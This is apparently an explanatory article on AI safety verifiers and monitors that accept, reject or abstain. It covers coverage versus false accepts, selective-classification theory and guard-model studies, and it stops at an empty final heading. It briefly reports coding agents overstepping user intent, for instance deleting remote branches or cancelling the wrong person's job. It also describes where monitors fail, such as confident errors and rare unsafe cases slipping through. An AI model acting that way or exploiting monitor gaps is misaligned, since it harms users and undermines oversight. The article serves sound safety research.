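# Safety Verifiers That Abstain: What Zero False Accepts Costs

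## What does it mean for a safety verifier to make no false accepts?

A safety verifier judges the output or actions of another system, usually an AI model. It can accept a case and clear it, reject the case and block it, or abstain and leave the decision to someone else. A verifier may be a fixed program, a language model with written instructions, or a mixture of the two. A verifier that runs while the other system is in use is called a monitor.

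A false accept is an unsafe or incorrect case that the verifier clears. For most purposes this is worse than wrongly rejecting a case, so zero false accepts is an attractive result for a developer to report. But a verifier can easily achieve it by abstaining whenever a case looks hard. The value of the result therefore depends on how many cases the verifier left undecided and what happened to them.

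### Two uses

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Originally, it asked for permission by default before each of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic therefore built a mode in which a second model reads the riskier commands and allows or blocks each one before it runs. Some of the cases it should block come from Anthropic's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote repository, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

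Neither command is dangerous in itself. The verifier has to determine whether the user authorised it, and sometimes needs more information than the command contains. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar check in the code editor Cursor. A command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file, so their verifier can open the file before it decides. Checks like this are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 2026, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a second agent that approves low-risk actions without interrupting the user.

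The other common use of a verifier is to check finished work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value* (2026) tested a verifier that looks at an agent's completed task and either rejects the result or lets it stand. Of 229 runs on retail tasks, a reference check found 137 invalid and 92 correct. The verifier rejected 83 of the invalid results and 16 of the correct ones. It let the other 54 invalid results stand, though in six of them the agent had not said it was done.

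### Abstaining, rejecting and refusing

These verifiers mostly choose between two verdicts. Cursor's "hooks", small programs that users write to check an agent's tool calls before they run, add a third. A hook can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" is an abstention, though it does not always work as one. On Cursor's forum, ragnoroct complained in *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks* that only "deny" meaningfully changed what ran, because "allow" and "ask" did not override the editor's stored permissions.

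Escalation means passing an undecided case to another judge, either a person or a more expensive model. Claude Code's auto mode has a crude form of escalation. It falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, even if none of the blocked cases was undecided.

A rejection settles the case. In auto mode, a blocked command goes back to the agent with a reason, the agent usually finds another route, and no person has to review the command. An abstention leaves the command waiting for a decision, so it is a separate verdict only if another judge takes the case. Otherwise, abstaining amounts to accepting if the surrounding software runs whatever the verifier did not reject, and to rejecting if the software blocks whatever the verifier did not accept.

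Abstention also differs from a chatbot's refusal to answer. When a verifier abstains, someone else's output still needs a decision. A chatbot's refusal is closer in effect to a rejection, because the chatbot withholds its own output and that usually ends the matter.

Verifiers abstain for different reasons. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that check whether citations are real and that may answer "uncertain". One of them, bibtex-updater, looks each entry up in databases and abstains when it finds no matching record. A language model abstains when it does not commit to an answer. Either way, the person who receives the entry gets no verdict, but the language model's abstentions depend heavily on its prompt. Rewording the prompt moved Claude Sonnet's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%, so an abstention rate describes a verifier in a particular set-up.

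### A running example

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of them unsafe, and that two verifiers judge the same actions. The figures are invented.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 9,500 (20 unsafe) | 1,500 (none unsafe) |
| Rejects | 500 (180 unsafe) | 100 (60 unsafe) |
| Abstains | 0 | 8,400 (140 unsafe) |

The basic rates follow from these counts.

| Measure | How to compute it | Verifier A | Verifier B |
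|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Unsafe cases accepted ÷ all unsafe cases | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 0 ÷ 200 = 0% |
| Acceptance risk | Unsafe cases accepted ÷ all accepted cases | 20 ÷ 9,500 = 0.21% | 0 ÷ 1,500 = 0% |
| False rejections | Safe cases rejected | 320 (3.3% of safe cases) | 40 (0.4% of safe cases) |
| Coverage | Cases decided ÷ all cases | 100% | 1,600 ÷ 10,000 = 16% |
| Abstention rate | Cases undecided ÷ all cases | 0% | 84% |
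| Selective risk | Wrong verdicts ÷ cases decided | 340 ÷ 10,000 = 3.4% | 40 ÷ 1,600 = 2.5% |

B does better than A on every measure of error in the table, but A blocked 180 of the 200 unsafe actions and B blocked only 60. B abstained on the other 140, so they don't count as false accepts. Whether they do any harm depends on the reviewer catch rate, which is the share of unsafe escalated cases that the reviewer blocks. If there is no reviewer and the software runs undecided actions, 70% of all the unsafe actions go through. If the software blocks undecided actions instead, it blocks 8,260 safe actions in addition to the 40 that B had already blocked by mistake.

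B does not do much sorting for the reviewer either. It leaves 84% of the actions to review, and 1.7% of those are unsafe, compared with 2% in the original stream.

The false acceptance rate and the acceptance risk are easy to confuse because both have false accepts in the numerator. But the acceptance risk also depends on how common unsafe cases are, so a low one may mean only that unsafe cases were rare. If the number of unsafe actions doubled to 400 and A made mistakes at the same rates as before, its false acceptance rate would still be 10%, but its acceptance risk would roughly double, to 0.43%. In the retail tasks, an extreme case, the final verifier let 39% of invalid results stand, and because more than half of all the results were invalid, 42% of everything it let stand was wrong.

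For this reason, developers often measure the two kinds of mistake on separate data. Anthropic reports a "false-negative rate" of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. "Positive" here means dangerous, so this is a false acceptance rate. On a different set of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the verifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. One can calculate the acceptance risk from these two numbers only if one also knows how often agents overstep in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise measured its reviewer's usability by approval rates on internal traffic and its safety on partly synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

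Selective risk has a different weakness. It counts a wrong accept and a wrong reject as equally bad. B's 2.5% comes entirely from 40 safe actions it blocked, but a verifier that accepted 40 unsafe actions instead could have the same selective risk.

Many verifiers produce a confidence score and abstain when it falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if low scores mark the cases that the verifier gets wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Calibration is a related and stricter property. It requires stated confidence to match actual frequency, so nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 should be correct. In *HALLMARK*, the better-calibrated language models lowered their false-positive rate by abstaining on the tenth of entries where their confidence was lowest. The curve for bibtex-updater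 was flat, so its abstentions barely changed that rate.

### The verifier that accepts nothing

A program that replaced B and abstained on all 10,000 actions without reading them would make no false accepts and no false rejections. *Selective Prediction* (Chen, 2017), a set of university lecture notes, uses this case to explain why an error count is not enough, since a classifier that never predicts has a misclassification rate of zero but is useless. The notes therefore divide error by coverage to get risk. For the program that always abstains, this gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, a reasonable result for a verifier that has made no decisions to judge.

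A program that rejects every case also makes no false accepts. Its coverage is 100% because it decides every case, but its 9,800 false rejections reveal the problem. So when someone reports zero false accepts, coverage is the first number to ask for, and the number of false rejections is the second.

*VerifiQuant* (2026) reports error and coverage together. It adds a series of checks to a language model that answers financial questions, and tests the result on 250 well-posed questions and 80 malformed ones that have no proper answer. Without the checks, the model answered 99.2% of the well-posed questions and gave a confident number on 48.8% of the malformed ones. With the checks, these figures fell to 84.0% and 10.4%. Reporting only one figure would make one of the two systems look clearly better. Coverage here means the share of well-posed questions answered, because the paper does not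 assume any particular mix of good and bad questions in real use.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which studies how to turn written rules for agents into automatic checks, reports a zero of this kind in an appendix. In a preliminary run on synthetic data, the system automated about 33% of the evaluations, and the step that chose which ones to automate caused no missed violations. The paper says this holds "by construction rather than empirically", because the system enforced a check automatically only if the check had matched a reference judge on held-out cases. A judge handled the remaining two thirds of the evaluations. The paper bases no claims on this run, but the run is a fair illustration of how such zeros arise.

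### Where the idea comes from

VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, a bibliography, lists a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow as the first to introduce the option to abstain in classification. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Smudged print made some characters ambiguous, and an undetected misreading was the most serious fault such a machine could have. Chow therefore let the machine "reject" a pattern, by which he meant withhold a decision about which character it was. The pattern then went to a rescan or manual inspection. Later writers call this abstention, and it differs from a verifier's rejection of an unsafe action.

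Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both this paper and its sequel of 1970, which states the rule compactly. For each pattern the machine works out the probability of every possible character, and it withholds a decision if the highest of these is below 1 − *t*. The threshold *t* comes from three costs:

*t* = (cost of withholding − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

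If a correct reading has a loss of 0, a manual inspection a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 100, then *t* is 0.01, and the machine should decide only when its reading has at least a 99% chance of being correct. As the loss from an error grows, *t* shrinks and the machine decides fewer cases. Chow noted that avoiding one error usually means rejecting more than one reading, because some readings that would have been correct are also sent for inspection. The 1957 paper describes an "error-free system", which names a character only when no other character could have produced the signal, and otherwise abstains. How often it abstains depends on the quality of the printing.

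Chow's rule weighs errors against abstentions, but Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, ruled errors out. They asked for a learning algorithm that takes examples of a concept and produces a program with three outputs: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". The algorithm is reliable if the program outputs "Yes" only when the true answer is yes and "No" only when it is no. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they added a second. With high probability, the program must output "I don't know" on no more than a small fraction ε of cases, where the user picks ε in advance. Their 1994 paper, quoted in Zhou's *Selective Prediction* (2017), calls an algorithm that meets this limit "useful". How small ε can be without giving up reliability, and so how much coverage is possible, depends on the information the learner starts with.

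Their own algorithm meets both requirements with the help of a teacher, who breaks a complicated concept into simple steps and teaches them one at a time. Their example is the tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions such as age, income and family relationship. At each step the learner keeps a list of every simple formula that fits the examples so far. It classifies a new case only when all the formulas on the list give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", as it might for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. The method assumes that the true formula is always on the list, so any answer shared by the whole list must be correct. That is a strong assumption even for tax law. For a concept like "a command the user would not have wanted", nobody has a list of candidate definitions that is sure to contain the right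 one.

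## How much must a verifier abstain to make no errors?

How much a verifier must abstain depends mainly on how well its confidence scores separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Verifier A in the running example decided all 10,000 cases and got 340 of them wrong. If those 340 verdicts had been its least confident, it could have avoided every error by abstaining on 3.4% of cases. If only false accepts mattered, 20 abstentions would have been enough. But confidence scores rarely separate errors this well, and a verifier whose scores separate them poorly may have to abstain on almost everything.

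### Chow's rule and the price of avoiding an error

For a verifier that chooses between two verdicts, Chow's rule uses the probability *p* that a case is safe and the penalty *c* for abstaining, where an error has a penalty of 1. As stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the verifier accepts if *p* is above 1 − *c*, rejects if *p* is below *c*, and abstains otherwise. If *c* is 0.2, it rejects when *p* is below 0.2 and accepts when *p* is above 0.8, so it accepts whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

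Lowering *c* reduces errors, but each further error avoided takes more abstentions. The first cases to become abstentions are those at the cut-off, where the chance of error is *c*, so avoiding one more error takes about 1/*c* more abstentions. That is five when *c* is 0.2, a hundred when it is 0.01 and ten thousand when it is 0.0001.

Every case on which the rule abstains has at least a chance *c* of error, so deciding those cases would produce errors at a rate of at least *c* times the abstention rate. The abstention rate therefore cannot exceed the error rate at full coverage divided by *c*, as Hellman and Raviv (1970) showed in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. For example, a verifier that would get 1% of all cases wrong at full coverage abstains on at most 10% of them when *c* is 0.1. When *c* is 0.01, the limit is 100%, so it allows any abstention rate.

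Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds that one can calculate the error rate from the abstention rates at different thresholds, without counting errors. All of this assumes exact probabilities, which real verifiers do not have. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimated with error, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

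### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers draw a risk-coverage curve by ranking test cases from most to least confident, then computing coverage and selective risk at each point down the list. Suppose a verifier judges ten cases and its 4th and 10th most confident verdicts are wrong. Its selective risk is zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at 40% coverage, falls to 11% at 90% and ends at 20%. The verifier is right on eight of the ten cases, but its coverage at zero error is only 30%, because that figure depends entirely on where its most confident mistake ranks.

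Chow's rule picks a point on the risk-coverage curve by assigning a penalty to each abstention. One can also cap the risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Requiring zero errors is the strictest possible cap on risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how good the risk-coverage curve can be for a classifier that learns from a limited number of examples. At one end of the curve, the classifier decides every case, and ordinary learning theory describes how low its error can be. At the other end, it must have zero risk with certainty, which they call "perfect learning". They asked how much coverage can still be guaranteed under that requirement.

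### Deciding only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the true rule for labelling cases belongs to a known set of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and that every training example has the correct label. Their strategy is Rivest and Sloan's agreement rule without the teacher. It discards each hypothesis that gets a training example wrong, and decides a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses give it the same label.

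The classifier can apply the strategy without listing the hypotheses. It adds the new case to the training set with the label "safe" and checks whether any hypothesis fits all the examples, then does the same with the label "unsafe". If both labels fit, it abstains.

No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can decide more cases. If a strategy decided a case on which two remaining hypotheses disagree, the hypothesis it went against might be the true rule, and the training data would be the same either way.

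For a finite set of hypotheses, the strategy's coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − [(ln 2) × |*F*| + ln(1/δ)] ÷ *m*

where *m* is the number of training examples and |*F*| is the number of hypotheses, or the number of possible cases if that is smaller. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 93%. With only 1,000 examples it is 30%.

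The corresponding bound for ordinary learning contains ln |*F*| in place of |*F*|. With the same 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, it guarantees that a classifier that never abstains errs on at most 0.1% of cases. To make no errors, the classifier may have to abstain on 7% of cases. The bounds differ because the proof for ordinary learning rules out bad hypotheses one at a time, whereas the zero-error proof considers every group of hypotheses that might survive together. There are 2^|*F*| such groups, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to |*F*|.

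El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that the bound is close to the best possible. In their worst case, each hypothesis labels a single rare item positive and everything else negative. A negative example then rules out only the hypothesis that labels that item positive. Until the positive item appears in training, the classifier must abstain on every rare item it has not seen. With the figures above, there is at least a 5% chance that it abstains on 1.2% of cases or more. A verifier looking for one dangerous command among many rarely used ones would be in a similar position.

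When the set of hypotheses is infinite, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the hypotheses are straight lines. All the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs through the gap between them. The lines that fit the training examples agree on the area enclosed by the examples on each arc, but this area is a polygon that meets the arc only at its corners. A new case almost certainly falls between two corners, where some of these lines misclassify it. The classifier therefore abstains on every new case, however many examples it has seen.

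The same problem is easy for a classifier that may make a few errors. The paper quotes a standard bound showing that 10,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that any line fitting them is wrong on at most 0.7% of new cases. So a classifier can be more than 99% accurate and still have no coverage at zero error.

Abstention can be lower when the data follow a more favorable distribution. For straight-line classifiers on a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the abstention rate is at most of the order of (log *m*)^(*d*²) ÷ *m*, where *d* is the number of features and δ is fixed. This bound shrinks to zero as *m* grows. With two features the exponent is 4, so the bound is useful for a large training set, but with ten features the exponent is 100, and no training set that could exist is large enough to make the bound informative. Actual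 abstention may be much lower than this upper limit, but the bound offers no assurance about a verifier that reads long agent transcripts.

### What label noise changes

The guarantee also fails if some labels are wrong. One mislabelled example can eliminate the true rule, and the remaining hypotheses may then all agree on a wrong answer. Sometimes even the true rule cannot avoid errors, because two cases that look identical to the verifier have different correct labels. For example, two users may send the same request to "clean up old branches" when only one wants the remote copies deleted.

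El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2011 paper *Agnostic Selective Classification* extended their method to noisy data and replaced zero error with a weaker guarantee. With high probability, the classifier does at least as well as the best hypothesis in the set on the cases it decides. If that hypothesis is wrong on 3% of those cases, the classifier may be too.

The new strategy keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, so that a few bad labels do not eliminate the best one. It again decides only where all the remaining hypotheses agree. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on abstention takes at least four times as many examples with noisy labels, compared with about twice as many in the noise-free case with finitely many hypotheses.

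To make this practical, El-Yaniv and Wiener defined a "disbelief index" for each case. They retrained the classifier while forcing it to give the case the opposite label, and measured how much its training error rose. A small rise means that both labels fit the training data almost equally well, so the classifier should abstain. They compared this score with the usual one, distance from the decision boundary, on six medical datasets. On one of them, Pima, the usual score never brought the error below 8%, however many cases it left undecided. With the disbelief index, the error fell steadily to zero as the classifier abstained more.

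### A perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use as their benchmark a classifier that is more confident in all its correct answers than in any of its wrong ones. The share of cases it could decide without error would equal its accuracy on all cases, so a classifier with 95% accuracy could decide 95% of cases without error. If it decided more, it would make errors, and its accuracy would be 95% divided by the share of cases it decided. The benchmark assumes that every error is avoidable in principle. They call the distance between a real classifier and this benchmark the selective-classification gap.

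A language model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 5,537 answers to which Mistral-7B had assigned a confidence of at least 0.95 and found that only 74.6% were correct.

| Coverage | Actual accuracy | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 80% | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| 70% | 79.1% | 100% |

The last column follows from Rabanser and Papernot's formula. At 70% coverage, the model abstained on about 1,660 answers, about 600 of which were wrong. About 810 of the answers it gave were also wrong. A second model, Qwen-8B, did slightly better, with accuracy rising from 73.8% to 82.0% at the same coverage.

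Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources.

| Source | What it means | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | The input does not settle the correct answer | Repeated labelling, and training methods that tolerate wrong labels |
| Limits of the model | The model is too simple to represent the best rule | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers score higher than right ones | Scores that draw on more information about each case |
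| Statistical noise | The test set is too small to measure the curve or set the threshold precisely | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and changed conditions | Training stopped short of the best fit, or new cases differ from the training data | Better optimisation, and adaptation to the new data |

Because these sources interact, one cannot always tell how much of the gap each explains. A larger model, for example, may give both better answers and better confidence scores. In image-classification experiments, the gap grew with label noise and with heavier distortion of the test images, and shrank with more capable models. A changed environment is a particular concern for a safety verifier, which may then make errors with high confidence.

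### Why rescaling confidence barely helps

A common response to overconfidence is to calibrate the scores after training. If only 90% of the cases scored 0.99 turn out to be correct, calibration maps 0.99 to 0.90 and adjusts the other scores in the same way. The new scores match actual accuracy better, but if the mapping preserves their order, the most confident half of the cases stays the same, errors included, so the risk-coverage curve does not change. Calibration can change how many cases pass a fixed threshold such as 0.95, but that only moves the verifier to another point on the same curve.

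The most widely used method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With three or more possible answers, this can occasionally change how cases rank by confidence. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, two cases have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, their confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. Such swaps require an unusual pattern of scores, and they cannot happen with only two possible answers. Temperature scaling therefore does not change the curve for a verifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe".

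Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, support this. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of three neural networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good abstention. Scores of 0.2 for every right answer and 0.1 for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but they would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Luo and colleagues therefore train the language model to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Training rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, and does both more strongly when the model has ranked the answer among its most confident. This gave a better trade-off between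 risk and coverage than training for accuracy or calibration. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that judge other outputs, and derives limits on how many pairs of cases the learned score puts in the wrong order.

### Accept, reject or ask a stronger verifier

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) analyses systems that can send undecided cases to a stronger verifier. A weak verifier, such as a language model, gives each response a score *W* between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as a person or a program that tests the response, can settle whether it is correct but requires more resources. The system uses only *W* to decide whether to accept the response, reject it, or defer to the strong verifier. The analysis assumes that the strong verifier is always right, but a tired human reviewer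 might make mistakes.

The best policy minimises the sum of three terms:

share of cases sent to the strong verifier + *L*₁ × false acceptance rate + *L*₂ × share of good cases rejected

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are penalties that the user chooses. Let *a*₀ be the share of bad cases and *a*₁ the share of good ones, and suppose that the weak verifier is calibrated, so that a response with score *W* is correct with probability *W*. Each possible action then has an expected cost for that response:

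- Asking the strong verifier costs 1.
- Accepting costs (*L*₁/*a*₀) × (1 − *W*). The response is bad with probability 1 − *W*, and dividing by *a*₀ is necessary because the false acceptance rate counts errors per bad case.
- Rejecting costs (*L*₂/*a*₁) × *W*, by the same reasoning.

The system should take the cheapest action. Accepting is cheaper than asking when (*L*₁/*a*₀) × (1 − *W*) is less than 1, which rearranges to

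*W* > 1 − *a*₀/*L*₁

Likewise, rejecting has a lower expected loss than asking when *W* is below *a*₁/*L*₂. This result is the two-threshold theorem, under which the system rejects low scores, accepts high ones and asks about those in between. If both penalties are small enough, there is no middle band and the system never asks.

If 2% of cases are bad, as in the running example, and *L*₁ is 100, the acceptance threshold is 1 − 0.02/100, so the system accepts only scores above 0.9998. The threshold is this strict because one false accept counts as much as 5,000 calls to the strong verifier. If bad cases were ten times rarer, the threshold would rise to 0.99998, since each false accept would be a larger share of all bad cases.

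As *L*₁ grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1. In the limit, the system accepts a response without a strong check only if its score is exactly 1, which under perfect calibration means the response is certain to be correct. If the weak verifier never gives that score, the system accepts nothing without a strong check. Requiring zero false accepts therefore makes coverage depend on how often the weak verifier gives a score of 1, regardless of how the threshold is chosen.

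The lowest achievable cost is the average, over all cases, of the cheapest action:

*V* = E[min{1, (*L*₁/*a*₀)(1 − *W*), (*L*₂/*a*₁)*W*}]

This formula shows why calibration alone is not enough. A verifier that gives every response the same score can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell responses apart. A useful verifier also needs sharpness, which is Kiyani and colleagues' term for having scores that are often close to 0 or 1. The invented verifiers below are all calibrated. For each one, 2% of cases are bad, *L*₁ is 100 and *L*₂ is 10.

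| Scores given by the weak verifier | Cases sent to the strong verifier | Cost *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on every case | 100% | 1 |
| 0.999 on 95% of cases, 0.619 on the rest | 100% | 1 |
| 1 on 95% of cases, 0.6 on the rest | 5% | 0.05 |

The second verifier separates easy cases from hard ones almost as well as the third. But its error rate on the easy cases, one in a thousand, is still too high given this penalty, so all of them go to the strong verifier.

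Real scores may also be too coarse for such thresholds. In their mathematics experiments, Kiyani and colleagues prompted the weak verifier, a language model, for a score with two decimal places. The only such score above 0.9998 is 1.00, and the model would have to be right at least 9,998 times out of every 10,000 that it gave a score of 1.00.

### Learning the thresholds during use

The theorem requires calibrated scores, but Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, does not. The user sets targets for the false acceptance rate and the share of good cases rejected. The algorithm starts with two thresholds and adjusts them whenever the strong verifier returns a verdict.

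With a false acceptance target of 5%, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.95 of a step when the strong verifier finds a bad response that scored above it, and falls by 0.05 of a step when the strong verifier finds a bad response that scored at or below it. These changes balance when 5% of bad responses score above the threshold. The rejection threshold works the same way with good responses.

The algorithm also sends a small random share of confident cases to the strong verifier, because accepting every high-scoring response without a check would leave the bad ones undetected. Since only a sample of these cases is checked, the algorithm gives each checked case more weight by dividing the step by the probability of a check.

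Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. This holds for any stream of cases and any weak verifier. With random checks on 10% of confident cases, a step size of 0.05 and 95% probability, their formula gives a margin of 94 percentage points after 200 bad cases and 7 points after 20,000. The target must also be above zero, so the algorithm can keep the false accept rate low but cannot guarantee zero false accepts.

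The experiment used small Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program that had the solution acted as the strong verifier. Both language models are old now, and the trade-off matters more than the accuracy. The two error targets were equal in each run, and the last column is the number of calls to the strong verifier divided by the number of moves scored.

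| Error targets | Puzzles solved | Strong calls per puzzle | Moves sent to the strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 | 63% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 55% |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 39% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 24% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 14% |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 | 0% |

With 1% error targets, the system solved almost as many puzzles as it did when the strong verifier checked every move. It made 46% fewer calls to the strong verifier but still sent it more than half of all moves. Tightening the targets from 10% to 1% more than doubled that share. In separate runs that tracked the thresholds, the acceptance threshold ended at 0.80 with a 10% target and at 0.988 with a 5% target. Measured error rates were close to the targets but sometimes slightly above them. For example, the false accept rate was 5.4% in the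 run with the 5% target.

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the reduction in strong calls depended on difficulty. GPT-4o-mini solved 92% of the easier problems on a single attempt, and the weak verifier's scores were mostly near 0 or 1, averaging 0.90 for correct solutions and 0.33 for incorrect ones. On the hardest problems, the model solved only 48% on a single attempt, and the average scores were closer, at 0.64 and 0.26. The system reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 strong calls per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 calls when the strong verifier checked every solution. That is about 29% fewer calls, but with a larger loss of accuracy than in Sudoku.

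The algorithm's guarantee applies to the average over all cases, because the algorithm decides whether to ask using only the weak score, not what the case is about. A verifier could keep its overall false acceptance rate at 1% while accepting every bad case of one rare kind. Kiyani and colleagues suggest thresholds that vary with the context as a next step, which would require controlling errors separately for each kind of case.

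## How do existing verifiers reach low or zero error, and how many cases do they leave undecided?

Existing verifiers keep their error rates low in four main ways. They may decide a case only when a confidence score is high, only when several judges agree, only when they find evidence that settles it, or only when they have a proof. The share of cases they leave undecided ranges from none to more than 98%. Many of the published error rates measure selective risk, which includes wrong rejections, and only some measure false accepts alone.

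### Raising a confidence threshold

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always reflect how they reached the answer. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that classifies whether reasoning is faithful in this sense. The detector uses the model's internal activations at each layer and each step of the reasoning to produce a verdict and a confidence score, and it abstains if the score is below a threshold.

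Mohammad and colleagues choose the threshold using labelled examples and a maximum error rate of 25%. For each candidate threshold, they measure the error rate among the examples that score above it and add a margin for sampling error. They pick the lowest threshold at which the total is at most 25%. With that threshold, the detector abstained on 51% of reasoning traces.

| Coverage | Error rate among decided traces |
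|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 6.3% |
| 45% | 20.3% |
| 65% | 27.8% |
| 85% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 32.1% |

Mohammad and colleagues also report 24.9% at 50% coverage. That figure includes a margin for sampling error, so it does not conflict with the 20.3% measured at 45% coverage.

SIFT was right on 68% of all traces, so a perfect confidence ranking would have let it decide that many without error. It managed only 5%. At the low end, its scores rank cases in the wrong order. The figures in the table imply that it was wrong on about 24% of its least confident 15% of traces, but on about 52% of the 20% just above them. A simpler method did about as well. Mohammad and colleagues trained an existing detector four times from different random starting points and averaged the results. At 70% coverage, the difference between this average and SIFT was not statistically significant.

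Guard models screen the inputs and outputs of AI services for harmful content and attacks. A company that has promised not to read its customers' data cannot easily check whether its guard model is right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) therefore trained a second model to estimate the probability that each of the guard's decisions is correct. The service keeps a decision only if this estimate is above a threshold. Using about 46,500 inputs from 13 datasets, they repeatedly trained the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, because real traffic also differs from training data.

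The three guard models made errors on 33% to 44% of these inputs when they decided every input. With the best second model for each guard, the service could keep 24% to 36% of decisions at an error rate of 10%, or 38% to 52% at 15%.

Some privacy rules forbid even another model from reading the text. For this case, Faulkner and colleagues removed personal details, converted the text into a list of 3,072 numbers, kept only the sign of each number and added random noise. At an error rate of 10%, the service could keep 14.4% of decisions from the guard GPT-OSS-Safeguard and under 2% from the guards Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. A network of the same design that received the full numbers gave the best overall trade-off between risk and coverage for Granite Guardian, so most of the extra abstention came from the information lost in the privacy step.

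Even the better coverage figures may be hard to reproduce in practice. Faulkner and colleagues found the 10% point using labelled test data, which shows where the errors are. The second model's probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average, so a company without labels could not use them to find the right threshold.

The simplest confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tested this score on six fairly small, general-purpose language models. Each model decided whether to flag about 1,400 items, around half of them harmful. Hu then assumed that a human reviewer would handle the least confident half of the decisions, and measured the error rate on the rest.

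| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B made about 190 errors, and about 160 of them were in the half that went to review. Its confidence scores ranked the answers well, but about 30 errors remained among the 700 answers it was most confident in. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models but gained the least from abstaining, which fits the earlier point that good calibration does not ensure a good ranking.

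These error rates also don't separate missed harmful items from false alarms. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% and flagged 85%. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models without abstention. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in one dataset with a much broader list of harms. A confidence threshold would catch such items only if the guard had low confidence in its answers, but it may have high confidence that an item does not break its own policy.

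### Requiring several judges to agree

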